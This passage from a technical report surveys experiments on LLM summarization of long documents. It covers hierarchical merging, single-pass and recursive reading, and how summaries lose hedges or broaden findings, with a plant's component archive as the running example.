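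It is also a single case, known because it ended badly. Engineers presumably omit thousands of such sentences without consequence, so the case can't be used to estimate how often an omission causes harm.

### Telling the summarizer what to keep

One remedy is to instruct every summarizer to preserve interfaces, limits and assumptions about other components. In the payment example, this would preserve all three facts. JPL similarly recommended that people identify every hardware input to the software's decisions and document how each input behaves.

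*When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of why such instructions work. Several models each read part of a long list of numbers, and the task is to find the second-smallest number overall. If each model reports only the second-smallest number in its own part, the right answer can get lost. A planning model therefore changes the instruction so that each model reports the two smallest numbers in its part. In tests with models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B, a planner's instructions gave better results than simple manual ones, both on this task and on questions about long texts.

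However, the planner knew the final question, while someone preparing an overview of hazards has to guess which kinds of fact will matter. A model told to keep "unexpected outputs" might include the lander's false signal, but could easily omit it if told to keep "interfaces and limits". Xu and colleagues also found that splitting the text worked badly for guessing the name of a masked character in a long dialogue, because the clues depended on each other too much for the partial reports to capture them.

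Length is another difficulty. If each of the plant's 400 documents contributes 60 words on interfaces and limits, the resulting 24,000 words will not fit on the shift manager's page. The operator could keep them in a separate register and have a model check it for conflicts. The register would be about 32,000 tokens, which would fit into a single call.

### Reading everything at once

Step 2 of the argument fails if the model reads both documents in a single pass, because both are then in its context. But the model still has to connect the two facts, and *Oolong* (2025), a set of tests in which the answer depends on information spread throughout a long text, suggests that this gets harder as the text gets longer. On artificial texts, GPT-5's score fell from 86 at 8,000 tokens to 46 at 128,000, and Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 91 to 62.

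Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, made a version closer to the problem of interaction hazards. Its 20 questions require the model to examine nearly all pairs of entries in a text of 32,000 tokens, the same length as the plant's register. GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 when it read the text in one pass. It scored up to 76 when the text was kept outside its context and it wrote programs that went through the text and called further models on selected parts.

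A score of 0.1 probably exaggerates the weakness. The questions ask for every matching entry, and that list can be extremely long, whereas a safety reviewer would be glad to get even one real hazard. Stronger models have also appeared since GPT-5. But the result does show that a model may not compare facts even when they are all in its context.

Working through the source with programs helped less on the ordinary *Oolong* questions. For GPT-5 on texts of 1,000 to 4,000,000 tokens, *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) lists results of 59% with the whole text as input, 64% with the recursive procedure and 72% for a coding agent that could search the text with its own programs. Some texts were longer than GPT-5's context window, which put single-pass reading at a disadvantage.

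### Putting questions to the source

A manager who suspects double charging can have a model search the original notes for what happens when a reply is late. The 2 seconds and the missing duplicate check are both relevant to that question, so the local-relevance argument no longer applies. The overview only has to raise the suspicion, and the words "tries again" may be enough.

To look for hazards that nobody suspects, one can ask standard questions about every connection, such as what happens if a message arrives late, twice or not at all. Four questions about each of 300 connections make 1,200, a manageable number for a model. STPA, an established hazard analysis method, examines control actions in a similarly systematic way. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) trace STPA to the insight that most accidents in complex, software-intensive systems begin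 with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, while each component works as designed.

In 1986, Don Swanson connected findings from two separate bodies of medical research. One had linked Raynaud's syndrome, in which fingers and toes lose circulation in the cold, to thicker blood and clumping platelets. The other had found that fish oil reduces both. As *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recounts, nobody had directly connected the two until Swanson proposed that fish oil might help patients with the syndrome.

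*Recent Advances and Future Directions in Literature-Based Discovery* (2025) describes the general pattern as the ABC model. A source concept (fish oil) and a target concept (Raynaud's syndrome) appear in separate literatures, and a bridge concept (blood thickness, for example) connects them. In closed discovery, the researcher already suspects a link and looks for bridges that support it, as a manager does when asking about double charges. In open discovery, the link itself is unknown, as in a general search for hazards, and there are far more possibilities to check. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* warns that most possible paths in a large network of concepts are meaningless, and that only experiments can establish which proposed connections are real.

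Swanson's case shows that a search can connect facts whose authors never connected them, as long as the original texts are available. His search was easier than many searches for hazards because both facts were findings that researchers had considered worth publishing, whereas the lander's false signal was a side effect in a test of its legs.

It also matters whether the answer comes from the source or from somebody's description of it. After the loss of Mars Climate Orbiter, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) had more than 50 senior experts look for ways Mars Polar Lander could fail, and they listed a premature touchdown signal. The contractor, Lockheed Martin Astronautics, then described the software's design and testing to them, and JPL reports that this left the team with no concerns. The error came to light during work on the next lander, when an engineer pressed the simulated touchdown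 button too early, released it, and was surprised that the engines still shut down.

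## Experiments comparing ways of merging partial summaries

Most experiments on merging partial summaries use novels, which are long enough to need summarizing in parts, and anyone who has read a novel can judge its summary.

In 2021, Wu and colleagues tested their fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 on 40 popular books from 2020. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the models' summaries from 1 to 7. Over 15% of the best model's summaries scored 5 and over 5% scored 6, but on average its summaries were clearly worse than the human ones and often read like lists of events.

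People also rated each step by comparing the partial summary only with the text it condensed. These ratings were much higher than the ratings of whole-book summaries, which Wu and colleagues attributed to errors adding up from layer to layer. In another test, a second model answered questions about books and films from the summaries alone. Its answers were better with the summaries one layer below the top than with the final summary (21.0 against 18.5 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer).

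Some errors came from summarizing a passage without its context. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand, meaning for a dance. The model didn't have the rest of the chapter and summarized this as a marriage proposal. Descriptions of an industrial plant can be ambiguous in the same way, since "the line is down" could refer to a pipe or a data connection.

### Coherence, faithfulness and omission in book summaries

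Chang and colleagues had GPT-4 summarize 100 new books, averaging 190,000 tokens, by both hierarchical merging and incremental updating. Four proofreaders, working without the books, marked everything confusing in the summaries. They found 353 errors with merging and 840 with updating. The most common type was an omission, such as a "mysterious man" whom the summary never identifies. This method only catches omissions that make a summary confusing, so if a plant overview left out a worn valve, proofreaders might not notice.

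The proofreaders found the updated summary more detailed in 83% of pairs, but preferred the merged one overall by 54% to 44%. When Claude 2 updated its summary after every 88,000 tokens instead of every 2,048, the share of sentences that GPT-4 graded as free of confusion rose from 79% to 91%, about the same as with merging. However, with the larger pieces Claude 2 tended to concentrate on the end of the book. Its summary of one family saga left out the entire story of the first generation.

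For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) hired 14 people who had already read one or more of 26 recent books. These readers checked 3,158 claims against the books. The claims came from summaries that five models had produced by hierarchical merging.

| Model | Tokens per piece | Faithful claims | Summaries criticized for omissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2,048 | 72% | 85% |
| Mixtral | 2,048 | 69% | 65% |
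| GPT-4 | 2,048 | 78% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 100,000 | 78% | 81% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 180,000 | 91% | 52% |

The books averaged 121,000 tokens, so Claude 3 Opus must have read most of them in one piece, and its result is close to a test of single-pass summarization. Its lead probably has more to do with differences between the models than with the size of the pieces, since GPT-4 Turbo also had large pieces but was no more faithful than GPT-4 and drew more complaints about omissions. At least a fifth of the summaries by Claude 3 Opus overemphasized the ending.

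Text around the story also caused errors. Several models confused characters with people named in the author's biography or the dedication, and some invented whole storylines from this material. Component documents contain a lot of similar text, such as distribution lists and legal notices, which is probably worth removing before summarizing.

### Bringing source passages into each merge

Ou and Lapata tested whether hierarchical merging improves when the model sees original passages at every layer. Their sources were 151 US federal court cases and 194 literary works, all longer than 100,000 tokens and each with an expert summary of about 1,150 tokens. They used the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, Meta's open-weight model from 2024, and chose the passages in three ways:

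- **Extract** uses a small model that picks up to 20 key sentences. Its training examples were summaries by Llama, so it tends to pick sentences about the events that a summary would mention.
- **Retrieve** cuts the text into passages of about 100 tokens and runs a keyword search, with the intermediate summary as the query.
- **Cite** numbers the passages and tells the model to cite them as it writes. The most-cited passages go on to the next layer, and the program deletes the citations from the summary.

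Each method has two variants: Replace, which passes on only the passages, and Support, which adds them to the intermediate summaries.

The table gives the larger model's scores on two of the five measures. PRISMA splits the model's summary and the expert's into single facts and scores how well they match, so it penalizes both wrong additions and omissions. AlignScore estimates how well the source supports the model's summary.

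| Method | Court cases, PRISMA | Court cases, AlignScore | Books, PRISMA | Books, AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pass, source cut to fit | 41.5 | 77.6 | 35.2 | 57.9 |
| Plain hierarchical merging | 48.2 | 76.3 | 42.2 | 57.8 |
| Extract-Support | 49.7 | 79.0 | 45.6 | 58.5 |
| Retrieve-Support | 49.8 | 78.8 | 44.3 | 59.3 |
| Cite-Support | 46.8 | 83.9 | 40.8 | 57.0 |
| Extract-Replace | 42.7 | 79.9 | 23.5 | 59.7 |
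| Retrieve-Replace | 43.8 | 80.3 | 25.4 | 66.7 |
| Cite-Replace | 40.6 | 85.8 | 21.8 | 78.4 |

The two kinds of measure mostly favored different methods. Across both model sizes, Extract-Support scored highest in 9 of the 12 comparisons with expert summaries, while a Replace variant scored highest in all 8 comparisons with the source.

Replace scores well when compared with the source because its summaries stay close to the source's wording. But a passage of the source usually describes one event at length, while a summary of the same length would cover several. For the books, the Replace summaries often included details of casual dialogue or scenery. AlignScore doesn't penalize this because it measures only what the summary contains, so a plant overview made up of copied paint specifications would probably score very well.

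Support keeps the summaries for breadth and adds the passages for accuracy. Extract probably works best with Support because the extracted sentences cover the same events as the summaries. Cite did worse because the models struggled to cite accurately. Extract-Support beat plain merging by a modest 1.5 points on court cases and 3.4 on books, and Retrieve-Support did about as well.

With the smaller model, raising the merging limit from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens increased Retrieve-Replace's score on the books from 23.3 to 27.9. This was still below the 38.4 that Retrieve-Support scored with the 8,000-token limit.

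Ou and Lapata also checked the claims about one novel by hand. They found 73% of claims correct for Extract-Support, 59% for plain merging and 49% for Extract-Replace. This agrees with PRISMA but contradicts AlignScore, which on average scored Extract-Replace slightly higher than the other two. However, this is very little evidence, since the percentages suggest about 22 claims each for Extract-Support and plain merging, and the gap between them may be only three claims.

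The single-pass scores are hard to interpret because the model received only part of many court cases. Llama 3.1 can take 128,000 tokens, and the cases averaged 156,000.

### Overviews on several topics, and citations that survive merging

A plant operator may want several overviews, such as one on winter risks and another on water quality. *BookAsSumQA* (Miyazato, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar task on 30 old literary texts. Each method had to summarize every text from 14 angles, such as crime or romance, in at most 300 tokens. GPT-4o-mini wrote questions for each angle, and a model tried to answer them from the summary alone.

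On texts of under 20,000 words, hierarchical merging with GPT-4o-mini scored 25.7 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answers, against 22.1 for plain retrieval. On texts of 90,000 words or more, the two scored almost the same. Incremental updating scored slightly lower than merging at every length. GraphRAG, which summarizes communities of linked entities, scored lowest overall, with 14.7 against 22.5 for merging.

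Most of these differences are small, and the models may have known some answers from training because the texts are in the public domain. The practical difference is clearer, since a retrieval system indexes the source once and can then serve any number of topics, while hierarchical merging starts again for each one. Each new topic for the water-treatment plant would take another 141 calls.

In *sui-1*, Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) kept the citations between layers, which Ou and Lapata had removed. They gave every sentence of the source an eight-character label and trained a 24-billion-parameter model to put the right label after each claim. A stronger model wrote the training examples. It summarized documents of more than 30,000 tokens in pieces of about 15,000, then merged the summaries with all their citations. A shift manager using such a system could go directly from the final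 page to a sentence in a repair note, however many layers were in between.

Droste and colleagues used an LLM judge to compare sui-1 with Mistral Small 3.2, the model they trained it from. Both avoided unsupported content in 90.5% of cases, but coverage of the main points rose from 13% with Mistral Small 3.2 to 60% with sui-1. So the training made summaries more complete and easier to check, but apparently no more accurate. The comparison favours sui-1 because the test documents came from the same collection as its training data.

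None of the judge's five criteria covered whether the cited sentence supports the claim. The check on the training data only confirmed that each label existed in the source. A wrong citation could therefore pass, and it might be worse than no citation if it discourages the manager from looking further.

### Single-pass reading by newer models

Models with larger context windows allow a fairer comparison between summarizing in layers and summarizing in a single pass. In the recent tests, models mostly answer questions about documents instead of writing an overview, so the tests measure whether particular information is preserved, but not whether a model would have chosen to include it in an overview.

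The test by Akay and colleagues most resembles a plant's archive. It had 102 questions on sets of financial reports or academic papers, with about 11 documents and 200,000 to 250,000 tokens per set. Every document in a set was relevant to the answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 68.0 out of 100 with all the documents in its context. The layered system, with one agent per document and a final merge, scored 58.1 and cost 38% as much. Ordinary retrieval scored 33.0.

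Factors other than the merge could also explain the ten-point gap. The agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, and each could make at most five searches in its document. A system that read every document in full with the stronger model might have narrowed the gap, though it would have cost more.

*ChunkRank* (2026) found that Claude Haiku 4.5 answered single-fact questions about equally well whether it was given whole documents or pieces. On questions that combined several facts, the model scored 55.1 with the whole document and 34.6 with pieces. This fits the idea that splitting separates facts that belong together. But the documents for these questions were only about 1,300 tokens long and the pieces at most 256, and *ChunkRank* warns against concluding that whole documents are better in general.

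*Periscope* (2026) tested a small model that could take in 131,000 tokens. When the whole text fit, the model did 3.9 points better reading all of it than reading selected pieces. In a group where 44% of the texts were too long to fit, it did 3.3 points better with selected pieces. The two methods tied when every text was too long.

These results favour a single pass when the source fits the context window, at least up to about 250,000 tokens. The plant's archive is four times that size, and none of these tests used the strongest models of December 2026, so a single pass could compare better or worse with merging on the archive than it did here.

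### Querying the source instead of its summaries

In the recursive language models of Zhang and colleagues, the source stays outside the model's context, and the model writes programs to search it. The model starts with only basic facts about the source, such as its length and first few words. The results of the model's searches and of its calls to other models stay in the program's memory until the model assembles an answer.

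Zhang and colleagues compared this with compaction, which is essentially incremental updating. The model reads until its context is full, summarizes what it has and continues.

| Task | GPT-5, single pass | GPT-5, compaction | GPT-5, recursive | Qwen3-Coder, compaction | Qwen3-Coder, recursive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about program code | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 50.0 | 56.0 |
| Questions across 1,000 documents | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 38.0 | 44.7 |
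| Counting and comparing entries | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 44.1 | 48.0 |
| Finding matching pairs | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 0.3 | 23.1 |

The first two single-pass results are low partly because many of the texts exceeded GPT-5's context window. The GPT-5 comparison with compaction is also somewhat unfair because, to save money, the compaction summaries were written by the much weaker GPT-5-nano. The Qwen3-Coder results are probably a better guide. In those results, querying the source beat repeated summarizing by 4 to 7 points on three tasks and by 23 points on finding pairs, the task most like a search for interaction hazards.

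The advantage depends heavily on the model. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated the counting task with two other open-weight models. DeepSeek v3.2 rose from 0% in a single pass to 42% with the recursive method, though the 0% was partly due to answers in the wrong format. Kimi K2 fell from 87% to 60%. On a simple search for one hidden fact, both models scored 100% in a single pass and did worse with recursion.

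Letting the called models make recursive calls lowered DeepSeek's score on the simple search further, from 85% to 70%. Its average time rose to 345 seconds, compared with 3.6 seconds for a single pass. Asked once to find "magic numbers" hidden in the text, it listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics instead, so access to the source does not guarantee that the answer comes from it. Wang ran only 20 questions per condition, once each, so small differences mean little. Zhang and colleagues found that deeper recursion helped GPT-5 with pairs.

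A theoretical argument also supports separate calls. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, consider a model whose context holds S tokens. If the model works in one context and summarizes its own work to make room, it can solve the problems that an ordinary computer can solve with memory proportional to S. They prove that no other way of managing a single context does better. If the model instead passes subtasks to fresh copies of itself, which return only their answers, it can solve any problem that takes up to about 2^S steps.

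This result concerns working memory and assumes the input fits in the context. Yang and colleagues point out that when a fact is hidden in a long source, the difficulty is accessing it, which recursion alone doesn't make possible. The same limit applies to the upper layers of plain hierarchical merging.

Summaries can also help a model find the right part of the source. In *Structure-Exploiting Hierarchical Retrieval for Long Narrative Documents* (2026), a search that used an article's structure led to about as many correct answers as reading the whole article, with roughly a quarter of the text, though the articles had only 5,000 to 7,000 tokens. *VistaTree* (2026) found that descending a tree of summaries layer by layer scored 1.4 and 4.7 points lower on two sets of questions than choosing from one flat list. This may be because a wrong choice near the top hides everything below it. However,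 the flat list grows with the source and could become too long to read in one call for a large archive.

### When layers still help

Layers are needed when the source exceeds the context window, but they can also help when it fits. Xu and colleagues expect splitting to improve quality when a model makes more errors on longer inputs and the pieces depend on each other only moderately. Several models can also read different pieces at once, which can save time if their reports are short enough to merge quickly.

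Another advantage is easier updating. If one repair note changes and the division into pieces stays the same, only the summary of that note's piece and the summaries above it need rewriting, which takes 4 calls instead of 141. This doesn't work if each call also receives earlier summaries from its layer, because a change can then affect all later summaries. In a single pass, the model has to reread the whole archive after every change.

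The original documents should remain available in either case. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) predicts that when a system keeps only summaries, errors grow faster than the number of rounds of summarizing, because one mistake can affect what the system looks up for the next summary.

### From books and court files to component documents

A novel has one storyline and usually one author. Its neighbouring pieces belong together, so merging them is reasonable, and readers mostly agree on the main events. In a plant's archive, neighbouring documents may be unrelated, and which facts matter depends on what the manager wants to do. The book experiments also can't show whether contradictions between documents would appear in a merged overview.

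Court files are somewhat closer to component explanations, since judges and opposing lawyers write separate documents, but these still follow a single case. With the larger Llama model, replacing summaries with source passages lowered PRISMA scores by 4 to 8 points on court cases and by 17 to 20 on books. The original wording may therefore be more useful in technical documents than in books, because a single technical sentence often states an important fact outright.

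Fiction may also be unusually difficult. Wu and colleagues chose it for that reason, since a sentence in a novel typically describes one small action and the reader has to infer what it means for the story. A model could easily make fewer false statements about maintenance notes than about novels. Omissions could be worse, though, because 400 separate documents have no plot to help the model recognize what is important.

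## Experiments on certainty and scope in rewritten findings

A finding can be kept through every layer of merging and still change in meaning. Losing a qualifier can widen its scope, as when a result from three restarts in mild water became a general claim about pump B. It can also make the finding sound more certain. If "Vibration may have damaged the bearing" in an inspection report becomes "Vibration damaged the bearing" in the summary, a manager might order a new bearing before anyone has opened the housing.

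A similarity score, like a check for invented facts, can easily miss changes in certainty or scope. In *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026), models summarizing and rewriting clinical documents often turned phrases like "possible pneumonia" into "pneumonia". The outputs scored around 82% on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, in every condition, including those where the models kept far more of the hedges.

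### Broader conclusions in summaries of research

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured scope in 4,900 summaries by ten models. The sources were 200 abstracts from leading journals such as *The Lancet* and *Nature*, and 100 full-length articles on clinical studies. Two experts coded the conclusions of every text as restricted or generalized. A text counted as generalized if it contained at least one of the following:

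- a generic, which is a present-tense claim about a whole category with no quantity attached, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a result in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the sample that produced it
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should use a treatment

One study found that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes who were on certain other treatments or none. LLaMA 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for young people with the disease. The summary omitted the dose, the duration and the comparison with placebo, and it called the drug safe although the study's conclusion did not mention safety.

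The table shows the share of texts with generalized conclusions for the 100 medical abstracts. For some models, Peters and Chin-Yee also tried a prompt that told the model not to introduce any inaccuracies.

| Text | Plain request | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | |
| Claude 2 | 19% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | |
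| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 56% |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51% | |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |

Peters and Chin-Yee subtract the abstracts' own overgeneralization rate of 20%, which gives rates of up to 73% for LLaMA 3.3 70B. If anything, this understates the problem, because the model broadened 73 of the 80 abstracts that left room for a broader conclusion. The Claude models' rates did not differ significantly from the abstracts' rate.

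These rates depend heavily on verb tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition, and for the four older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense under every prompt. Some of these changes are mild. One abstract reported that coffee "did not" cause significantly more irregular heartbeats in a trial, and the summary changed this to "does not". The measure would be useless for an operating manual, which is in the present tense throughout. In a test report, though, a manager needs to know when a summary has changed "restarted" to "restarts".

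Asking for accuracy made generalized conclusions more likely in every model that received the request except Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and raised the odds by a factor of 1.9 overall. Peters and Chin-Yee compare this to people who think of a pink elephant because someone told them not to, but they have not tested the idea. The instruction didn't mention scope, which could explain why it didn't help, but not why it increased generalization. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76%.

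Peters and Chin-Yee compared the models' summaries of full-length articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new studies for doctors. The experts' conclusions were about as restrained as those of the articles. For GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek together, the odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times those of the experts. The comparison excluded the Claude models, which had done best on abstracts. Summaries from a university press office would probably have been a less demanding benchmark than those of the experts.

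Models may broaden claims because they rate broad claims as more believable than people do. In the surveys of *Generics in science communication* (2026), models rated generic scientific conclusions higher than both laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 also preferred generics for reporting science, whereas the human respondents disliked them.

### Research reports by models of late 2026

Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) come closest to a replication on recent models in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. They call a conclusion "smoothed" if it draws on several sources and has some support in them, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole. To find such conclusions, they have a model extract the main takeaways from a report. One agent then searches the cited documents for evidence supporting each takeaway, and a "skeptic" agent searches for limits and counterevidence.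 A judge model reads both collections, sorted by topic, and scores the takeaway from 1 (no smoothing) to 5.

A score of 3 or more means the takeaway is materially misleading. On 65 research questions, 27% of takeaways from OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, as did 29% from GPT Luna 5.6, about half from Claude Opus 5.5, 60% from Claude Sonnet 5 and 93% from Gemini Deep Research. The scores are rough, since a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

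This was partly because Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited and Sonnet 5 only 2%. Both relied on search excerpts for the rest. Singha Roy and colleagues therefore gave the two models the full text of the cited documents, instructions to calibrate their claims to the evidence, or both.

| Condition | Misleading takeaways, Luna 5.6 | Misleading takeaways, Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
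| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

A plant operator would supply the full documents, so the last two rows are the relevant ones. They suggest that an instruction about the strength of claims can work where a general request for accuracy did not, if the input includes the limitations. They also suggest that a good recent model with good instructions still overstates between an eighth and a quarter of its conclusions.

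A recurring error that matters especially for system overviews is concluding that parts work together when no source has tested the combination. One report concluded that three techniques for making AI models cheaper to run would together keep large models fast. Each technique had worked in some setting, but none of the sources had tested them together. An overview could similarly report that the backup pump starts in 10 seconds and the backup generator in 15, and conclude that the plant recovers from a power cut within half a minute. This is the reverse of missing an interaction hazard, because the overview presents as reliable a combination that nobody has examined.

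Models often recognize such overstatements when asked. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) asked six systems, including GPT-6 Astra, whether anyone had already studied particular research questions. For questions from 40 newly accepted papers, the systems claimed 43 times that an earlier paper nearly answered the question, and 34 of those claims were wrong. When the models compared the paper with the question in a separate call, they rejected 31 of the 34. Astra judged 98% of the questions to be open when it had to answer yes or no, but only 8% of its ordinary answers made this plain, mostly because it overstated what related papers had done. Across 22 models, the more capable ones judged better but had a larger gap between their judgments and their ordinary answers. This supports using a second call to compare each sentence of a plant overview with its component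 document, even if the same model makes that call.

Making a model grade the evidence can also lead to too much caution. In *CalBrief*, Fu, Kang and Zhao (2026) built a pipeline that used fixed rules to label how well 96 research takeaways were supported. It matched the human label in 3% of cases, while answering "moderate" every time would have matched in 64%. Much of the mismatch comes from the scoring, because the pipeline could answer "uncertain" or "insufficient evidence" while the human labels allowed only "moderate" and "weak". Fu and colleagues attribute about 63% of the pipeline's shortfall against plain prompting to these extra labels. Still, a system overview that marked nearly everything as uncertain would be of little use to a shift manager.

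### Measuring changes in certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, looked at certainty alone. If c(x) is the degree of certainty that a text x expresses, then the change from an original xₒ to a model's rewrite xₘ is

δ = c(xₘ) − c(xₒ),

and certainty distortion is the share of rewrites for which δ is not zero. The difficulty is that nobody can read c(x) off a text. Earlier classifiers scored each text separately and gave nearly everything a high score, which left little room to detect differences. Belem and colleagues instead show both texts to GPT-5.4 mini, without revealing which is the original, and ask which one states the finding with more certainty, on a five-point scale. They ask twice with the order swapped, and count the pair as a tie if the two answers point in opposite directions.

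To check this measure, 129 people judged 240 pairs. They agreed with each other only weakly (0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). GPT-5.4 mini's judgments correlated with the average opinion at 0.47, compared with 0.34 for a typical individual. The model is therefore a reasonable substitute for a human reader, but any single judgment could easily be wrong.

The experiments used 397 scientific findings, each one sentence long, and 800 sentences from chest X-ray reports. Half of the X-ray sentences were chosen because they contained a hedge. Five models paraphrased all of the sentences, rewrote the scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*, and simplified the X-ray sentences for patients. In one case, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size", which drops the hedge "appears" and the detail that the heart was at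 the upper end of normal.

| Certainty distortion | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | X-ray, paraphrase | X-ray, simplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 38% | 44% | 26% | 13% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 48% | 75% | 29% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60% | 75% | 24% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 58% | 31% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64% | 69% | 38% | 26% |

These totals include changes in both directions. In news style, Claude 4.5 Haiku raised the certainty in 50% of cases and lowered it in 25%. Most models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, but GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 70B raised and lowered it about equally often on science. On X-ray reports, Llama lowered certainty more often than it raised it.

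Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 distorted 56% of the news-style findings, compared with Haiku's 75%, but it distorted 27% of the X-ray paraphrases, nearly the same as Haiku's 29%. The full GPT-5.4 distorted as many news-style findings as GPT-5.4 nano, though it raised certainty less often (15% against 23%).

Instructions reduced distortion somewhat. Belem and colleagues first told the models to preserve the meaning, then added an instruction not to hallucinate, and then one to preserve the certainty of the original. With all three instructions, average distortion fell from 51% to 40% for scientific paraphrases and from 64% to 42% for news style. The last instruction also made increases and decreases in certainty about equally common. That removes the bias on average, but a reader who relies on a single sentence about one pump can still be misled.

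Greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable next word, increased distortion by 9 to 20%, mostly towards greater certainty. This conflicts with the benefit Peters and Chin-Yee found at temperature 0, which is practically the same setting. The two studies used different models and measured different things, so both results could be right. The most probable wording might keep an abstract's past tense but omit an unusual hedge. Until somebody measures both on the same summaries, a low temperature is not a dependable remedy.

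### Whole documents

Du and colleagues tested a task closer to real summarizing. They annotated 1,200 clinical documents, averaging 572 words, marking 9,184 medical conditions and the words that showed how certain the writer was. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) then summarized the documents for a doctor taking over the patient's care.

The summaries mentioned 50 to 55% of the marked conditions. Of those mentioned, 43 to 46% kept their original level of certainty, and 38 to 42% became definite statements. Multiplying the share mentioned by the share that kept their certainty gives about 23% of all marked conditions. Instructing the models to preserve hedges and add nothing raised this to between 33 and 42%, partly because the models also mentioned more conditions. When the models rewrote the documents for patients, they preserved certainty less often, and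 the instruction helped less.

These figures are approximate because a program marked the phrases, and reviewers found 82% of a sample correct. More than a third of the marked phrases were clear denials such as "no evidence of", so the test covers more than hedging. As in Zyskind's experiment, recognizing the problem was easier than avoiding it. When asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the right level of certainty for 78% of phrases.

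Whether a hedge survives summarization may depend on its style. In *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection* (2026), summaries of Japanese YouTube videos lost conversational hedges and gained formal ones, but the gain was smaller than the loss. A summarizer might therefore be more likely to drop a technician's "seems a bit rough, I think" than an engineer's "the results suggest wear".

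Belem and colleagues also applied their measure to whole texts, and found distortion in 15 to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts but only 2 to 5% of the sentences in X-ray reports. In the abstracts, increases in certainty were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases. They have not checked this version of their measure against human readers.

None of these experiments used documents about a technical system, and most used single sentences or abstracts. X-ray reports are probably the closest match to inspection reports, since in both an expert describes one particular object on one particular day. Models distorted X-ray reports less than general scientific claims. Belem and colleagues suspect this is because the training data covers such claims, so models fall back on familiar wording, but doesn't cover the particular patient. If so, models would distort notes on one plant's valves less than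 general statements about how a type of valve behaves. However, the low distortion rates for whole X-ray reports are hard to reconcile with the heavy losses that Du and colleagues found in clinical documents, which included radiology reports. The tasks differed, and summarizing creates much more pressure to cut hedges than rewriting at full length.

### Repeated rewriting

Belem and colleagues had each model paraphrase its own output five times to imitate several layers of processing, and compared every version with the original. Claude 4.5 Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of X-ray sentences after one rewrite and 40% after five. The later rewrites had less effect than the first, each raising the certainty of roughly 7% of the remaining sentences. If each had affected 20% of them, the total would have reached 67%. The share of sentences with lowered certainty stayed flat.

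For scientific findings, unlike the X-ray sentences, most of the change came with the first rewrite, and later ones added little. Belem and colleagues suggest this may be because the X-ray sentences contained about three times as many hedging words (4.8 per 100 words, compared with 1.5), so they had more left to lose after the first rewrite. A merging tree with four layers would fall within the range they tested, although each layer would also shorten the text.

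Facts can also change when weak models process a text many times in a row. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models with 7 to 9 billion parameters translate short English texts into another language and back, up to 100 times. With Llama 3.1 8B and Thai, a news item about a lorry driver fined for dropping stone slabs on a passing car became one about a small car that received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it. With French, the losses per round were small. In chains that used both French and Thai and alternated between two models, about 6% of the claims still agreed with the original after ten rounds.

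Simple rephrasing in English also lost facts over 100 rounds, though more steadily. In the translation chains, tighter instructions and a low temperature reduced the loss. At a temperature near zero, the text stopped losing facts after the first two rounds. These results show that a bad chain can lose many facts, but they are weak evidence about four calls to a strong model.

Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, ran a test closer to current practice. Each brief contained twelve invented facts, such as names, deadlines and prohibitions, and a model had to pass on all of them through six steps. The briefs took five formats:

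- free prose
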